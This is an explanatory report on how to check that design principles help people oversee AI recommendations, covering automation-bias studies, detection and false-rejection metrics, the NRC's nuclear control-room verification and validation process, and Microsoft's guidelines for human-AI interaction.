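# Checking that design principles help people decide safely with AI output

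## What a decision environment is and what checking it involves

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to recommend decisions and have a person accept or reject each recommendation before it takes effect. In bank lending, for example, a model uses an applicant's income, credit history and loan purpose to estimate the risk of default, then recommends approval or refusal. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes an arrangement for such a system in which a loan officer or risk manager makes the final decision. They weigh exceptional circumstances, such as a recent job change or temporary hardship, and may override the recommendation.

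A decision environment is everything around a person that shapes a decision made with AI output, including the screen, timing, workload, training, targets and authority. Whether the officer catches a bad recommendation depends on this environment as well as on skill. The officer may miss one if the risk score is in large red type at the top of the screen while the payslips are three clicks away, if there are forty files to finish by five o'clock, or if a manager receives a weekly list of everyone who disagreed with the model. A design principle is a general rule for shaping the environment, such as "show the evidence behind a recommendation".

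In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) sort much the same material into human factors (knowledge, skills, motivation), technical factors (the model's reliability, the interface, warnings) and organisational factors (time, resources, responsibilities). They define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary. They judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a bank's oversight is not effective merely because an officer is present.

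### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

The worry that people stop checking once a machine offers an answer comes from research on aircraft cockpits. In the 1990s, psychologists studied pilots whose computers had taken over tasks such as navigating and diagnosing malfunctions. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, uses the term in its title for the errors people make when they treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People make omission errors when they miss a problem that the machine failed to flag, and commission errors when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

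People can miss more events when a monitoring aid fails to prompt them than when they have no aid. Skitka tested this in *Automation*, a report for NASA, with 80 students on a simulated flight task. The students had to steer, watch gauges and respond to 100 events, and half of them had an aid that prompted them when an event occurred. On six events the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges in front of them were always accurate.

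The participants were undergraduates doing a simplified task with no lives or money at stake, so the size of the effect does not carry over to a bank or a hospital. Other research supports the direction of the effect. Skitka reports that a parallel simulator study with pilots also found automation bias, even in two-person crews. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares Airbus and Boeing design philosophies and concludes that interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots.

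Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong. Automation bias is one cause, but an officer who is exhausted or fears the manager's weekly list will accept wrong output too. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring output that is right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure both, Raees and Papangelis (2026) trace under-reliance to causes such as confidence in one's own ability and a settled view that the machine's advice is inferior. Measures against over-reliance can easily cause under-reliance. For example, an officer who has heard a lot about the model's failures may start rejecting sound recommendations along with bad ones.

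### The main families of design principles

One family concerns what is on the screen. The loan officer should see the relevant evidence (the payslips, the missed payments) next to the recommendation, and some indication of how uncertain the model is. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional association, recommends in its *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* that users receive current information on the system's confidence and the reliability of the underlying data. More information does not always help, though. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for hypothetical patients. The clinicians chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily readable explanation.

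Besides choosing what to show the officer, the bank can choose whether to show the score first or let the officer read the file and form a view before the score appears. The EDPS describes radiology workflows that take the second approach and suggests that, where the task is not urgent, people be asked to decide before they see the AI output.

A related family of designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing, requires some effort before a person can accept a recommendation. For example, the approve button might stay inactive until the officer has recorded a provisional answer or marked the document that supports the recommendation. A bank that requires officers to explain every rejected recommendation gets a useful record, but if they can accept with one click, the rule makes agreeing easier than disagreeing.

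None of this helps an officer who has no time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. A lender could keep the loan officer's workload manageable by limiting the number of files per hour, or by sending only borderline applications to a person. The second option saves time but leaves mistakes the AI makes with high confidence unreviewed.

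In training on known errors, officers practise on real files the model got wrong, so they learn what its mistakes look like. HFES wants fresh training after every software update, because an update can change how the system behaves. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe the benefits of both training and confidence scores as inconsistent. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found that teaching people about omission and commission errors cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce the number of events they missed. A plausible reason is that people can check a wrong instruction but have nothing to check when an alert is missing.

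Officers also need authority to disagree with the system and to be able to use it safely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that overriding must not harm an officer's career when officers have a target for the number of cases they handle. Permission alone may not change much, because officers may still use it in the direction their employer rewards. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals, set in hiring and lending. Some participants received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that design. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations over the unfair ones, and the participants tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

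The last family is feedback on outcomes. An officer who never learns what became of past decisions can't use them to improve. In lending, the officer eventually finds out which approved loans went bad, but almost never finds out which refusals were wrong, because refused applicants don't get the chance to repay. A bank can partly fill this gap by having a second officer review a sample of refusals and report back.

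### Three questions about any principle

A bank could adopt all of these principles on paper while its officers still approve whatever the model recommends. Checking each principle therefore means asking whether it is written into the design, whether it is present in daily use, and whether people decide better because of it.

The answers can differ at either step. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. The design gave client advisers the authority to override the category, but that authority was largely missing from daily use. The EDPS recounts that advisers had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

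Skitka's second experiment shows that a design feature can be in place and still not reduce errors. For half of the participants, the display showed the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. An inspector could have confirmed that the prompt appeared as designed, but it had no effect on the number of errors of either kind. Training that told participants they must verify each instruction also had no effect.

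Verification means checking that a principle is present in the system and the workplace as people use them, by comparing the written design with practice. For the loan officer, an inspector would open the live screen under an ordinary officer's login, time some reviews, read the target sheets, and ask staff when they last overrode the model and what happened afterwards. Validation means testing whether people working in that environment perform safely enough. The bank would give officers a normal day's load that includes applications with known answers, some with wrong recommendations, and count how many of the errors they catch. HFES asks for tests of this kind with representative users in realistic conditions, including conditions in which the AI fails. Verification and validation are separate steps in the review process for nuclear control rooms.

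Regulators face a similar choice, now that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with empirical tests. A checklist might include items such as "there is a stop button" or "the overseer has received adequate training". An auditor can work through it quickly, but risks assuming that oversight works because its parts are in place. An empirical test measures whether overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly, but it needs specialists and money, its results may not transfer to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by testing where the checklist leaves doubt. That seems sensible, although a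 clean checklist can also be misleading, since the "Verify" prompt would have passed one.

A log of approvals, which organisations often offer as proof that a person was in control, typically holds a name, a time and the word "approved". It does not establish that any principle was present in daily use, because an auditor cannot tell from it whether the officer opened the payslips, whether the confidence score was on the screen, or whether a manager had warned against overrides. It also cannot show that anyone decided better, because it does not record whether the recommendation was right.

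The approval rate alone does not show whether people can tell good recommendations from bad ones. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS comments that such a figure may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgement was. Officers could have produced the same figure by rejecting exactly the bad recommendations or by rejecting one in twenty at random.

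### Counting errors

To tell those two groups of officers apart, an evaluator has to know whether each output was right. Every case then falls into one of four cells.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Correct acceptance | False rejection (under-reliance) |
| **AI wrong** | Missed error (over-reliance) | Detected error |

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs (the bottom row) that the person rejects. The false rejection rate is the share of right outputs (the top row) that the person rejects. The override rate is the share of all outputs that the person rejects or changes. It uses the total of the right-hand column, so it doesn't distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the overseer's task as signal detection, a framework that separates the ability to tell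 two things apart from the general readiness to raise an alarm. This separation matters because an officer who merely becomes more suspicious will raise both the detection rate and the false rejection rate.

Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Two reviewers each see all 1,000 and reject 40.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 10 | 38 |
| Right outputs rejected | 30 | 2 |
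| Wrong outputs accepted | 40 | 12 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Detection rate | 20% (10 of 50) | 76% (38 of 50) |
| False rejection rate | 3.2% (30 of 950) | 0.2% (2 of 950) |
| Errors left | 70 | 14 |

For the last row, we assume that rejecting a wrong output corrects it and that rejecting a right one creates an error. Reviewer A then leaves 40 missed errors and adds 30 new ones, for a total of 70, which is more than the 50 the AI would have made alone. Reviewer B leaves 12 and adds 2, for a total of 14. Both reviewers have the same override rate, so a manager who watched only that rate couldn't tell them apart.

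Under these assumptions a reviewer improves on the AI only by rejecting more wrong outputs than right ones. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false rejection rate, the condition is *pD* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or

*D* / *F* > (1 − *p*) / *p*.

When 5% of outputs are wrong, the detection rate has to be more than 19 times the false rejection rate. Reviewer A's ratio is about 6, and reviewer B's is about 360. If the AI improves until only 1% of its outputs are wrong, the threshold rises to 99. So as the AI becomes more accurate, reviewers have to be better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but they have fewer errors to learn from.

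Both assumptions can be wrong. An officer who rightly rejects a recommendation may replace it with a different mistake, such as the wrong loan amount. Some errors also do more harm than others. The EDPS contrasts a legitimate bank payment wrongly flagged as fraud, which annoys a customer, with a missed breast cancer, which can be fatal. If a missed error did more than three times the harm of a false rejection, even reviewer A would do more good than harm by catching 10 errors and creating 30.

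The table also lacks an unassisted baseline, which is how well the same people do the same task without the AI. Reviewer B made 14 errors to the AI's 50, but if B would have made only 10 without the AI, the system makes the bank's lending worse. HFES asks for this sort of comparison in safety-critical work, where it wants safety at least equal to that of manual operation.

Skitka's first experiment had such a baseline, and the result is more favourable to the aid than its six missed prompts suggest. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The aid improved performance overall but worsened it on the events where the aid failed. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm those failures do, so an evaluator needs both the total and the detection rate.

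Some researchers build the baseline into each case by recording the person's answer before and after the AI's advice appears. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, a 2025 paper on reliance, counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer and abandons it for the AI's wrong one. This is narrower than counting every wrong output that people accept, because it leaves out people who would have been wrong anyway. The paper acknowledges that when the person's first answer already matches the AI's, this method can't show whether the person relied on it. Most cases will be like this if the staff are competent and the model is good.

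Filling in the table takes work because someone has to establish the right answer for the outputs people accepted as well as those they rejected. An organisation can wait for outcomes, pay a second expert, or add test cases whose answers it already knows to the normal flow of work. Few studies have done this with the people who do the job. Raees and Papangelis narrowed 729 search results to 22 studies that objectively measured whether reliance was appropriate, and 20 of those used novices. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) found only 13 studies out of 481 that involved a concrete AI system and its intended users, and the most common measures were the users' own perceptions, trust and attitudes.

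## Nuclear control rooms: checking the design, then testing the crew

Nuclear regulators expect the designer to check the control room against written criteria, and then they expect tests with the people who do the job. In the United States this practice goes back to the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed, but the light showed only the electrical signal to the valve, not its position. They misjudged how much water was left and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

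The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, now reviews control rooms as well as mechanical equipment such as pumps and pipes. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* justifies this by citing studies of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and other accidents, which found that errors due to poor control-room design, procedures and training contributed significantly. US regulations now require a control room that reflects "state-of-the-art human factors principles" and some specific equipment, such as a console that displays key safety readings and an automatic indication that someone has bypassed a safety system.

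The NRC counts a principle as state of the art if practitioners accept it at the time, either because it appears in a peer-reviewed standard or because research or industrial practice supports it. A designer can easily meet that test for the height of a console, but will find it harder for an AI aid that has no history in control rooms.

### The review model

The NRC published the first version of the review model, NUREG-0711, in 1994 and the third revision in November 2012. *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) cites that revision as the source of the agency's detailed review procedures, so it is still current. The 2026 document, NUREG-0700, is the companion volume, with guidelines for individual displays, alarms and controls. Both documents set out what NRC staff will accept, but the legally binding requirements are in regulations, licences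 and orders.

NUREG-0711 has twelve elements, which cover a design from the first plan to daily operation. The applicant sets up a qualified human factors team and studies what went wrong in earlier plants. Analysts list the functions that keep the plant safe and decide whether to assign each one to people, machines or both. They break the human share into tasks, work out how many people the tasks require and what qualifications those people need, and identify the human actions that matter most to safety. Designers then produce the interface, the operating procedures and the training. Verification and validation are the tenth element. The last two are installing the design and monitoring human performance once the plant is running.

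Suppose a plant wants to add an AI aid to its control room. When an alarm sounds, the aid reads the plant's sensors and ranks the most likely causes, and the crew decides what to do. If the plant assigns diagnosis to the operators and treats the aid as a source of suggestions, the task analysis has to list everything an operator needs to diagnose the fault without it. If the analysis lists only "read the top-ranked cause", every later check will be too easy to pass.

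### Checking the interface

A new control room can have thousands of displays and controls, so the applicant picks a sample of operating conditions and inventories everything the crew uses in them. The inventory records each item's type, range, precision and location, with photographs or copies of screens, and someone has to confirm that it matches the real equipment.

In task support verification, the applicant compares this inventory with the task analysis. The NRC wants the applicant to record a "human engineering discrepancy" when the interface lacks something the crew needs, when an item is unsuitable (such as a gauge with too narrow a range), or when an item serves no task. Unneeded items count because they add clutter, but an item that looks unneeded may serve a task the analysts overlooked.

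For the alarm aid, the reviewer would ask what information an operator needs to doubt the top-ranked cause. The operator might need the readings that support each cause, the readings that contradict it, and a list of sensors that are out of service. If the screen shows three causes with percentages but not that a sensor has failed, the reviewer records a discrepancy.

Design verification compares the same items with human factors guidelines, either NUREG-0700 or a style guide that the NRC has reviewed. A reviewer may mark an item "acceptable" only if every instance of it fully complies, and must otherwise mark it "discrepant" and say where it departs from the guideline. On the alarm aid, the reviewer might find that red means "urgent" on the alarm panel but "high confidence" in the ranked list. The reviewer should then look for similar problems, because the same designer may have made the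 same choice elsewhere.

An aid could pass both checks and still not help anyone, like the "Verify" prompt in Skitka's second experiment. In the NRC report *Integrated System Validation* (NUREG/CR-6393), O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997) explain why a further step is necessary. Engineers used to treat a system as validated once they had shown that its components were reliable. The report argues that performance in a complex system emerges from how people, software, procedures and equipment work together, so nobody can infer it from the parts.

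### Testing the crew

Integrated system validation tests in a simulator whether crews keep the plant safe with the finished design. It comes after the applicant has resolved all significant discrepancies from the earlier checks. The people who run it may work for the same company as the designers, but they must never have been part of the design team.

**Scenarios.** The NRC asks applicants to test a varied sample of scenarios. Some should cover normal operation and others accidents, and some should include failed sensors or displays. The crew's tasks should include some that procedures define well, some that they don't, and the monitoring of automatic systems that matter to safety. The scenarios should also include conditions known to worsen performance, such as fatigue, noise, or a sudden rush of signals after a quiet period. Applicants must not favor scenarios that they expect to go well,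 that are easy to run, or that follow the textbook. Emilie Roth, a specialist in the field, gave a talk on searching for "edge cases" at a 2015 workshop, and the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA, 2021) published the proceedings.

One of the NRC's examples of a task that procedures do not fully cover would suit the alarm aid well. In a pressurised water reactor, radioactive water from the reactor flows through thin tubes in a steam generator and heats the clean water around them. If a tube ruptures, radioactive water leaks into the clean water, where radiation monitors normally detect it. If those monitors have failed, the crew sees only slight changes in pressure and water level, which other faults could also cause. To work out that a tube has ruptured, the crew needs to understand the plant's design and know which combinations of failures would produce those changes.

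Because the radiation signal is missing, an aid trained on typical ruptures might rank this one low and put a fault in the steam generator's water supply first. The test team would run that scenario and several related ones. In one, the aid ranks the right cause first. In another, the aid is correct but the cause looks odd, which shows whether crews reject good advice. In a third, the aid stops working halfway through.

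The team also has to decide how to produce the wrong ranking. Inserting one by hand guarantees that every crew faces the same error, but that error may not resemble the ones the aid really makes. Searching for plant conditions that cause the actual model to fail is slower but more realistic. The second option seems better for the main test, since the NRC wants the simulator to match the real interface closely, including the delay before information reaches the crew.

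Each scenario needs a script detailed enough for the team to repeat it. The script gives the plant's starting state, the failures and their triggers, the staffing level, and when the test ends. It also covers people outside the control room. If an operator phones a chemistry technician for a water sample, the person playing the technician should have a prepared answer.

Participants in the crew tests should be licensed operators, not trainers or engineers, and should vary in experience and age as the plant's staff do. This standard is much higher than that of research on reliance, which mostly uses novices. The NRC rules out members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews chosen for being good. Participants train until their performance is stable, but not on the test scenarios. Crews in the alarm test should therefore hear what any operator would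 hear about the aid's weaknesses, with no hint that its top-ranked cause will be wrong in the test.

The NRC wants evaluators to measure performance at several levels, starting with the plant itself, such as whether it exceeded any safety limit. The next level covers the crew's main tasks, such as diagnosing a fault, and the secondary work of finding the right screen. Evaluators also measure workload and situation awareness, which is how closely the crew's understanding of the plant matches its real condition. They record omissions and wrong actions separately.

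For the alarm aid, the main measure might be the time the crew takes to isolate the leaking steam generator. Evaluators would also note how long the crew pursued the wrong cause and which reading made them drop it. The applicant has to say in advance which measures decide whether the design passes and which only help explain what happened. Otherwise, a team could see the results and then choose the measures that make the design look best.

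**Pass marks.** Every measure needs a criterion, and the NRC lists four bases for one. The last column applies them to the alarm aid.

| Basis | What evaluators compare performance with | Example for the alarm aid |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A figure from engineering analysis | The crew isolates the leak before the steam generator overfills |
| Benchmark | One existing system that is already acceptable | Crews are no slower than with the present alarm display |
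| Norm | Many earlier systems | Diagnosis times fall within the range at comparable plants |
| Expert judgement | A standard that specialists set | Experienced supervisors rate the diagnosis as sound |

A requirement is the easiest criterion to defend because it comes from the physics of the plant. But crews might meet it with the aid and still be slower than they were without it. The benchmark would show this because it measures how crews perform without the aid. A sensible applicant would use both, and would run the benchmark on the ruptured-tube scenario as well as on the cases where the aid is right.

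### Threats to a valid result

A simulator test is useful only if it predicts how crews will perform in the plant. O'Hara and colleagues divide the inference from simulator to plant into four forms of validity, each of which can fail separately.

System representation validity depends on whether the test includes the people, events and equipment that matter in the real situation. A test of the alarm aid with all its sensors working would lack this validity, however good the simulator. Performance representation validity suffers if evaluators leave out an important aspect of performance, measure it poorly, or set a poor criterion. A team that asked operators whether they trusted the aid, but never timed their diagnoses, would have left out an important aspect of performance.

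Test design validity concerns whether the test procedure affects the results. If it does, nobody can tell what the design being tested contributed. The NRC describes several ways this happens. Test staff may give subtle cues or mark a crew generously because they want the design to succeed. Participants may want a particular outcome, try to guess what the evaluators are looking for, or work harder because someone is watching. Being watched matters a great deal when the main danger of an aid is that people stop checking it. A crew that is under observation and expects something to break will probably be more suspicious than the same crew on an ordinary night shift.

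The order of scenarios can also distort the results. A crew that has just seen the aid fail will distrust it in the next run. For validation, the NRC asks for a balanced order and advises against a random one, because there are too few crews for such effects to average out. NUREG/CR-6393 illustrates a balanced order with a Latin square of three crews and three scenarios. The first crew might take the scenarios in the order A, B, C, the second in the order B, C, A and the third in the order C, A, B, so that each scenario comes once in each position.

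Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the observed results show that the criterion is met, and whether the sample reflects actual performance. The NRC asks applicants to leave a margin for error, because performance in the plant may vary more than performance in the test. If a crew has 20 minutes to isolate the leak, five crews that finish in 6 to 8 minutes are much better evidence than five that finish in 17 to 19, although all ten pass.

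### Discrepancies, installation and monitoring

When a crew misses a criterion, the applicant records a discrepancy and works out how it affects the crew's tasks and the plant's safety systems. The NRC also asks the applicant to assess the combined effect of small discrepancies, since a confusing label and a slow screen might each be tolerable but cause trouble together. The applicant must resolve any failure on a pass/fail measure before the design is accepted, but can leave some lesser discrepancies in place if it justifies doing so.

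Suppose two of five crews spend eleven minutes on the wrong cause because the aid ranked it first, and then isolate the leak with five minutes to spare. They pass, but the test has exposed a problem. The plant could display failed sensors beside the ranking, or have the aid withhold the ranking when the radiation monitors are down. Either change might create a new problem, so the applicant has to evaluate it, normally with the method that found the original one, which here means testing crews in the simulator again.

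Before start-up, the applicant compares the installed control room, the procedures and the training with the design that passed. Monitoring begins when workers first load fuel. The NRC expects plants to follow trends in human performance, find the causes when performance gets worse, and correct them before safety suffers. It does not expect plants to repeat the full validation at intervals. Because real emergencies are rare, plants can collect much of the evidence on performance during operators' simulator training.

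This arrangement is harder to apply to an AI aid, because the supplier may retrain its model several times a year. The NRC wants a validation for any modification that changes the crew's tasks or makes them harder, but lets applicants skip it when the changes to tasks are minor. Retraining may change how the model ranks causes without changing any button or label. Rerunning the ruptured-tube scenario after each such update would be prudent, even if the supplier calls the update minor.

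### Validations in practice

Companies keep their validation test plans and results confidential, so outsiders rarely see the full record and often find it hard to check crew numbers and pass marks. For this reason, *Approaches to performance based evaluations of control rooms in the nuclear domain*, a review of industrial cases, relies mainly on conference papers and journal articles.

One of the larger published examples comes from Duke Energy, a US utility that upgraded turbine controls and control rooms at four nuclear units on three sites. *A graded approach to the human factors validation* describes how evaluators scaled the tests to the size of the change. They used a small set of targeted scenarios, with expert observers, simple rating scales and a crew interview after each scenario. The performance measures agreed with the experts' observations, which increased the evaluators' confidence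 in the method. The plant's managers considered the discrepancies the tests found relevant.

In one validation of a new turbine-control system, all the operators had completed the utility's training on it. The crew achieved its objectives in the scenarios with sufficient situation awareness, and the new system was clearly better than the old one for warming up the turbine and testing its valves. The evaluators still found a number of discrepancies, which they ranked by priority. These results are useful to the designers, but they are weaker evidence about rare accidents, because a turbine upgrade leaves most of the reactor's safety functions unchanged.

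Olkiluoto 3, a reactor on the Finnish coast, needed a test of its whole control room, where operators work mainly at computer screens in crews of three. Leitner and Miller (2022) describe the 2019 validation in *Human Factors Assessment of a New Control Room System*. They treated the trained operators, the operating manual and the main screens as one system. An outside consortium of two human factors firms planned and ran the study, which is stricter independence than the NRC asks for.

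### Few crews, late tests and arbitrary pass marks

A plant has only a handful of crews, and this limits what a validation can establish. Suppose five crews each face the ruptured-tube scenario once and all five succeed. If one crew in five would fail in the long run, there is still about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) of seeing no failures. More generally, when *n* independent crews all pass, the result rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above

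1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For five crews this limit is 45%. To bring it down to 5%, the plant would need 59 crews.

Defenders of the method can reply that validation provides more evidence than pass counts. Completion times show how much margin a crew had, as in the 20-minute example, and hard scenarios reveal more than easy ones. O'Hara and colleagues accept that validation has limits and say the safety evaluation as a whole should rest on several methods that have different weaknesses but support the same conclusion. This is reasonable for a conventional display, because engineers can also analyse its behaviour directly. It is less reassuring for an AI aid, because the other methods give little indication of how often the aid's ranking will be wrong.

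Another objection is that the test comes too late. By the time the crews enter the simulator, the design is nearly final and changes are expensive, so the applicant has a strong motive to explain discrepancies away. *Measurement sufficiency versus completeness* contrasts this with ordinary practice in user-centred design, where evaluators test early prototypes and improve them in rounds. The NRC agrees that applicants should test throughout the design process, but it treats early trials as part of interface design and calls only the final test validation.

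The NEA's *Multi-Stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019) builds on the 2015 workshop and develops the idea of validating in several stages. The Limerick plant in the United States took a similar approach. Evaluators did a preliminary validation of its new safety controls in Idaho National Laboratory's simulator in February 2023, according to the laboratory's *Limerick Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Upgrade Human Factors Engineering Preliminary Validation Report*.

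Early testing leaves fewer operators for the final evaluation because, under the NRC's criteria, people who took part in earlier evaluations should not take part in the final one. A plant with six crews that uses two for prototypes and one for the pilot test has three left. It can borrow operators from a similar plant, but they will know the old control room less well.

Pass marks are hardest to defend where no physical limit exists. Engineers can calculate when a steam generator will overfill, but not how much workload is too much. If the limit is 7 on a 10-point scale, a crew that reports 7.2 fails, and no one can explain why the limit is 7. One option is to use such scores only to explain what happened and let plant and task measures decide the result. Another is to build a safety case, a structured argument in which each piece of evidence supports or weakens a stated claim about safety.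 *Application of Systems Usability Case in an Integrated System Validation* applies this approach to real data from the modernised control room at Loviisa, another Finnish plant. It treats the discrepancies as evidence for accepting or rejecting claims about the system's quality.

This makes the reasoning visible and lets early tests count towards the final decision, but someone still has to judge how many discrepancies are enough to defeat a claim. For the alarm aid, it would be safest to require at least that the crew isolates the leak in time even when the top-ranked cause is wrong, however good the other evidence is.

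### What the guidance covers on AI

The basic method carries over to AI, but the detailed criteria lag behind. NUREG-0711 dates from 2012. In January 2026, O'Hara and colleagues updated five sections of NUREG-0700 and added one on how displays and controls work together. They edited the whole document for readability, but the section on automation was not among the five. The NRC has also examined whether its guidance is enough for adaptive automation, meaning systems that change how much they do according to circumstances. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International lists training and human factors engineering among the areas where US regulatory guides have gaps on AI.

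In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), human factors psychologists at the NRC, describe their concerns about automation and autonomy in general. They expect operators of new reactors to do little by hand and to supervise automatic systems through screens, with long quiet periods and sudden spikes of work when something goes wrong. They warn against trusting the automation too much or too little, and they want interfaces that show clearly what it will do next, as well as regular practice for rare events. The NRC has also begun research on how autonomous systems change the operator's role and what guidance its reviewers will need.

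Discussion of AI by name is more recent. The NRC held a session on human-AI operations, *Me, Myself, and AI*, at its annual conference in March 2026. In July, Bye wrote in *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026) that three years earlier nobody had mentioned AI and nuclear power in the same sentence, but that now even regulators embrace AI. Bye works at the Halden project in Norway, an international research programme on human performance in nuclear plants, and asks whether the same safety questions apply to every use of AI. According to its *Super Intelligence* page, the NRC is replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" in its communications under an executive order of 29 September 2026, which affects searches for its current policy.

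The depth of a future review will also depend on the plant. In 2026 the NRC completed *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, a new licensing rule for advanced reactors. It directs reviewers to the parts of a design that matter most to safety and are most likely to make human actions difficult. Morrow and Hughes Green explain that the rule distinguishes plants that need operators to control an accident from those that can control one without them. The same alarm aid would presumably face close scrutiny in the first kind of plant and much less in the second.

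## Microsoft's guidelines for AI products: inspecting an interface against a list

Software companies often check an interface by heuristic evaluation, which is cheaper than the checks nuclear plants use. A few specialists try out the product, compare it with a list of usability rules and note where it breaks them. The traditional rules fit AI badly. One of them is that software should behave consistently, but an AI feature may respond differently to the same request after an update or from another user. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), Amershi, Weld and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, therefore drew up 18 guidelines for products with AI features, grouped by when each one matters to the user.

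| When | Guidelines, in short |
|---|---|
| At first use | 1. Make clear what the system can do. 2. Make clear how well it can do it. |
| During use | 3. Act or interrupt at a suitable time. 4. Show information relevant to the task. 5. Follow social norms. 6. Counter social biases. |
| When the system is wrong | 7. Make it easy to call up. 8. Make it easy to dismiss. 9. Make it easy to correct. 10. Do less when in doubt. 11. Make clear why it did what it did. |
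| Over time | 12. Remember recent interactions. 13. Learn from the user's behaviour. 14. Adapt cautiously. 15. Invite specific feedback. 16. Show how the user's actions will affect later behaviour. 17. Provide overall settings. 18. Tell users about changes. |

Guidelines 1 and 2 concern what people expect of the system before they rely on it. A music app followed guideline 2 by introducing songs with "we think you'll like", which suggests that the app may be wrong. A navigation app broke the same guideline by giving arrival times without indicating how accurate they were.

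Guidelines 8 and 9 make it easier for users to disagree with the AI. One voice assistant showed "Tap to Edit" under each reminder it created, so a user could fix a wrong date at once.

Under Guideline 10, a system should request clarification or offer something more limited when the user's goal is unclear. A phone keyboard does this when it suggests three or four words instead of inserting one. The guideline covers only doubt about the user's goal, so a system can comply and still give a wrong answer to a request it interpreted correctly.

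Guideline 11 calls for access to an explanation. One navigation app labelled its suggestion the fastest route, so the driver could see what the app had optimised. Another suggested a "best route" without giving criteria, and the person inspecting it recorded a violation.

### How the researchers made and tested the list

The team collected 168 candidate recommendations from industry guidelines, public articles and scholarly papers. Three members sorted these into 35 concepts. The team then dropped concepts that were too vague ("build trust"), too specific to one kind of product or not specific to AI, which left 20. Eleven members tried the 20 on 13 products and features, then merged, split and removed guidelines until they had 18.

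Microsoft's researchers wanted designers to be able to tell from an interface whether a product applied a guideline, and they removed conjunctions so that each guideline had only one requirement. They also left out advice that they could not observe on a screen, such as being especially conservative when a system is new, or weighing the costs and benefits of acting under uncertainty. The list is easy to use for inspections partly because it omits some of these harder questions, which may matter more to safety than whether a product has an edit button.

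For the main test, the team recruited 49 practitioners, mostly researchers and designers, through mailing lists at a large software company. Each inspected one AI feature of a popular product for places where it applied or violated each guideline. The 20 products included email services, web shops and activity trackers. After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, the team had 785 responses: 313 applications, 277 violations, 89 neutral ratings and 106 judgements that a guideline did not apply.

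Violations were especially common for Guidelines 2 and 11, which both matter when someone has to decide whether to believe an output. One participant wrote of a shop's recommendations, "I have no idea why this is being shown to me." Guideline 10 was hard to judge in a single session. One participant said that judging it would require using the product for a long time, and perhaps knowing what went on behind the scenes.

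Inspectors also mistakenly marked a guideline as not applicable in 73 cases, when they had only failed to find an example, and confused one guideline with another in 56 cases. Amershi and colleagues reworded nine guidelines and showed the old and new versions to 11 experts, who preferred the new wording for eight. Five of the experts still found Guidelines 1 and 2 somewhat hard to tell apart.

This is more testing than other developers had reported at the time. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) compared the guidelines from Microsoft, Google and Apple and found that only Microsoft had described how it developed and evaluated its own. The tests covered the guidelines' relevance and clarity, but nobody measured whether people make fewer mistakes with a product that follows them.

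### Asking users about products that comply

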